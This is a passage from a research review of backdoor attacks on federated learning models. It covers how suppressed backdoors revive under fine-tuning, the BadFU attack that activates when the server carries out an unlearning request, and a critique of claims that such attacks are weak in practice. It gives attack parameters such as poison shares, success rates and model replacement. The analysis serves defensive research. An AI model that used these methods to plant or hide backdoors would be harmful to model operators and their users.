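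The layers near the output changed most, while many features in the earlier layers survived. The surviving features help the main task recover quickly, but they may also preserve parts of the backdoor. Zhu, Tang and colleagues describe the method as suppressing backdoors rather than removing every trace.

In the revival test, the treated models were fine-tuned on 10,000 images, 1% to 9% of which contained the trigger. When the triggered share exceeded 4%, the attack success rate returned to at least 89% in all four networks tested.

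The result shows that the treated models were still vulnerable, but not that the old backdoor was responsible. More than 400 poisoned images could be enough to plant a new backdoor in a clean model. In one of Lu and colleagues' federated tests, poisoning at most 1.7% of the CIFAR-10 training data produced an ASR of 99%. To tell whether the old backdoor had been revived or a new one planted, the researchers would have needed to use the same 10,000 images to fine-tune a model that had never been backdoored.

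Both of these studies used centrally trained models, and nearly all the defences they tested change a model more deliberately than ordinary honest training does. To find out whether a faded backdoor gives an attacker a head start in federated learning, researchers would need to:

- train two models with the same clients, data and random seeds, and attack only one of them;
- continue honest training until the ASR in the attacked model is close to that in the other;
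- submit the same few poisoned updates to both models, with the same trigger;
- compare how many updates each model needs before the ASR passes a set threshold, and how long the backdoor then lasts.

Researchers should repeat this comparison with several seeds, since a difference of one or two rounds could easily be chance. If the attacked model needed clearly fewer updates, the difference would measure how much the residual backdoor helps a returning attacker. A similar comparison would work for altered triggers, as long as the researchers optimised a separate trigger for each model with the same effort.

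### When forgetting helps the attacker

Forgetting can also help the attacker. An attacker who has already used a backdoor can remove it to hide the traces, so last month's model may have had a backdoor even if today's is clean.

The ASR can also rise without any new poison. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) showed that a backdoor in a centrally trained image model can be inactive at release and become active when the owner later fine-tunes the model on clean data.

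Lu and colleagues' BadFU attack plants a backdoor that becomes fully active only after the server carries out a request to unlearn some of the malicious client's data. In tests on four combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate was between 11% and 24% before the request. It rose to between 91% and 99% when the server retrained the model from scratch without that data, and to between 49% and 91% when the server used FedEraser instead. Main-task accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every case.

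Retraining didn't help here because the server left out only the data named in the request, and the attacker was still a client. Privacy laws can give people and organisations the right to have their data deleted, so a server can't simply refuse such requests. Unlearning requests from honest clients didn't activate the backdoor in these tests.

BadFU had favourable conditions. Only five clients trained the model, and the malicious one held most of the examples of the class it wanted the model to predict. The researchers expect the attack to be harder when there are many clients and each takes part less often. Still, an operator who measured a low ASR before the unlearning request and assumed it would stay low would have been wrong. Measuring ASR on one version of a model does not show how later versions will behave, even if every later change looks routine.

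### Evidence that attacks are weaker in practice

People who think the threat is exaggerated have a reasonable case. Many experiments, including several that Dao and colleagues or Lachnit and Karame re-examined, use conditions that favour the attacker.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that researchers often test attacks in which malicious clients take part on a fixed schedule, make up 20% to 50% of all clients, or enlarge their updates. In their own tests, the server randomly sampled 10 of 100 clients per round, between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and none enlarged its updates. They tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tabular data, using plain FedAvg with no defence against poisoning.

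The researchers compared two conditions. In the ideal one, all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical one, the data were uneven, slower devices trained less, and some updates never reached the server. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and recorded how much it varied, so that one lucky round couldn't make an attack look strong.

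Under ideal conditions, several attacks had an ASR close to 100% on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data. On hospital records from Texas, an attack that uses rare inputs remained effective, while a split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower ASRs at every share of malicious clients. On shopping records, the split trigger reached a high ASR at one share, but main-task accuracy collapsed there too, which an operator would notice. Adding more malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger.

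Several attacks still achieved high success rates on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. On the two text datasets, the stronger attacks did so with little loss of main-task accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, but a less uniform and less stable one than tests under ideal conditions suggest.

The experiments give better evidence for that conclusion than for its cause. The settings listed for the two conditions differ in how much the clients differ from one another, not in how the server samples them, so the gap between the results can't show how much random participation matters. The paper also doesn't report the triggers, the share of poisoned data and other attack settings, so it's hard to tell whether an attack failed because of the conditions or because of how the team set it up.

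The tests also don't measure decay, because the paper doesn't describe an attack window after which the malicious clients leave. A low ASR at the end of training could mean that honest clients erased the backdoor quickly or that the attacker failed to plant it.

One of the paper's arguments about participation is also too strong. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001% when the server samples a tenth of the clients per round. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so in five given rounds in a row is about 13%. The attacker can expect the first such streak within about 20 rounds.

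Ruling out enlarged updates is also debatable. Chen and colleagues found that enlarging updates can noticeably reduce main-task accuracy, and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid it. Lachnit and Karame saw such damage with FCBA, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not see it with model replacement. Model replacement is also the obvious choice for an attacker who is rarely selected for a training round. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only three list aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning.

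In other respects, even their practical setting may assume too powerful an attacker. One percent of ten million phones is 100,000 compromised devices. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of those phones and the server samples 1,000 per round. The server picks a malicious phone about once in 100 rounds, and unless the attacker enlarges its update, that update has a weight of one thousandth. A backdoor with a half-life of 11 rounds would lose 99.8% of its strength before the server picked another malicious phone. In a project run by five hospitals, by contrast, one malicious member with an equal weight contributes a fifth of every update, and no round has only honest clients until that member leaves.
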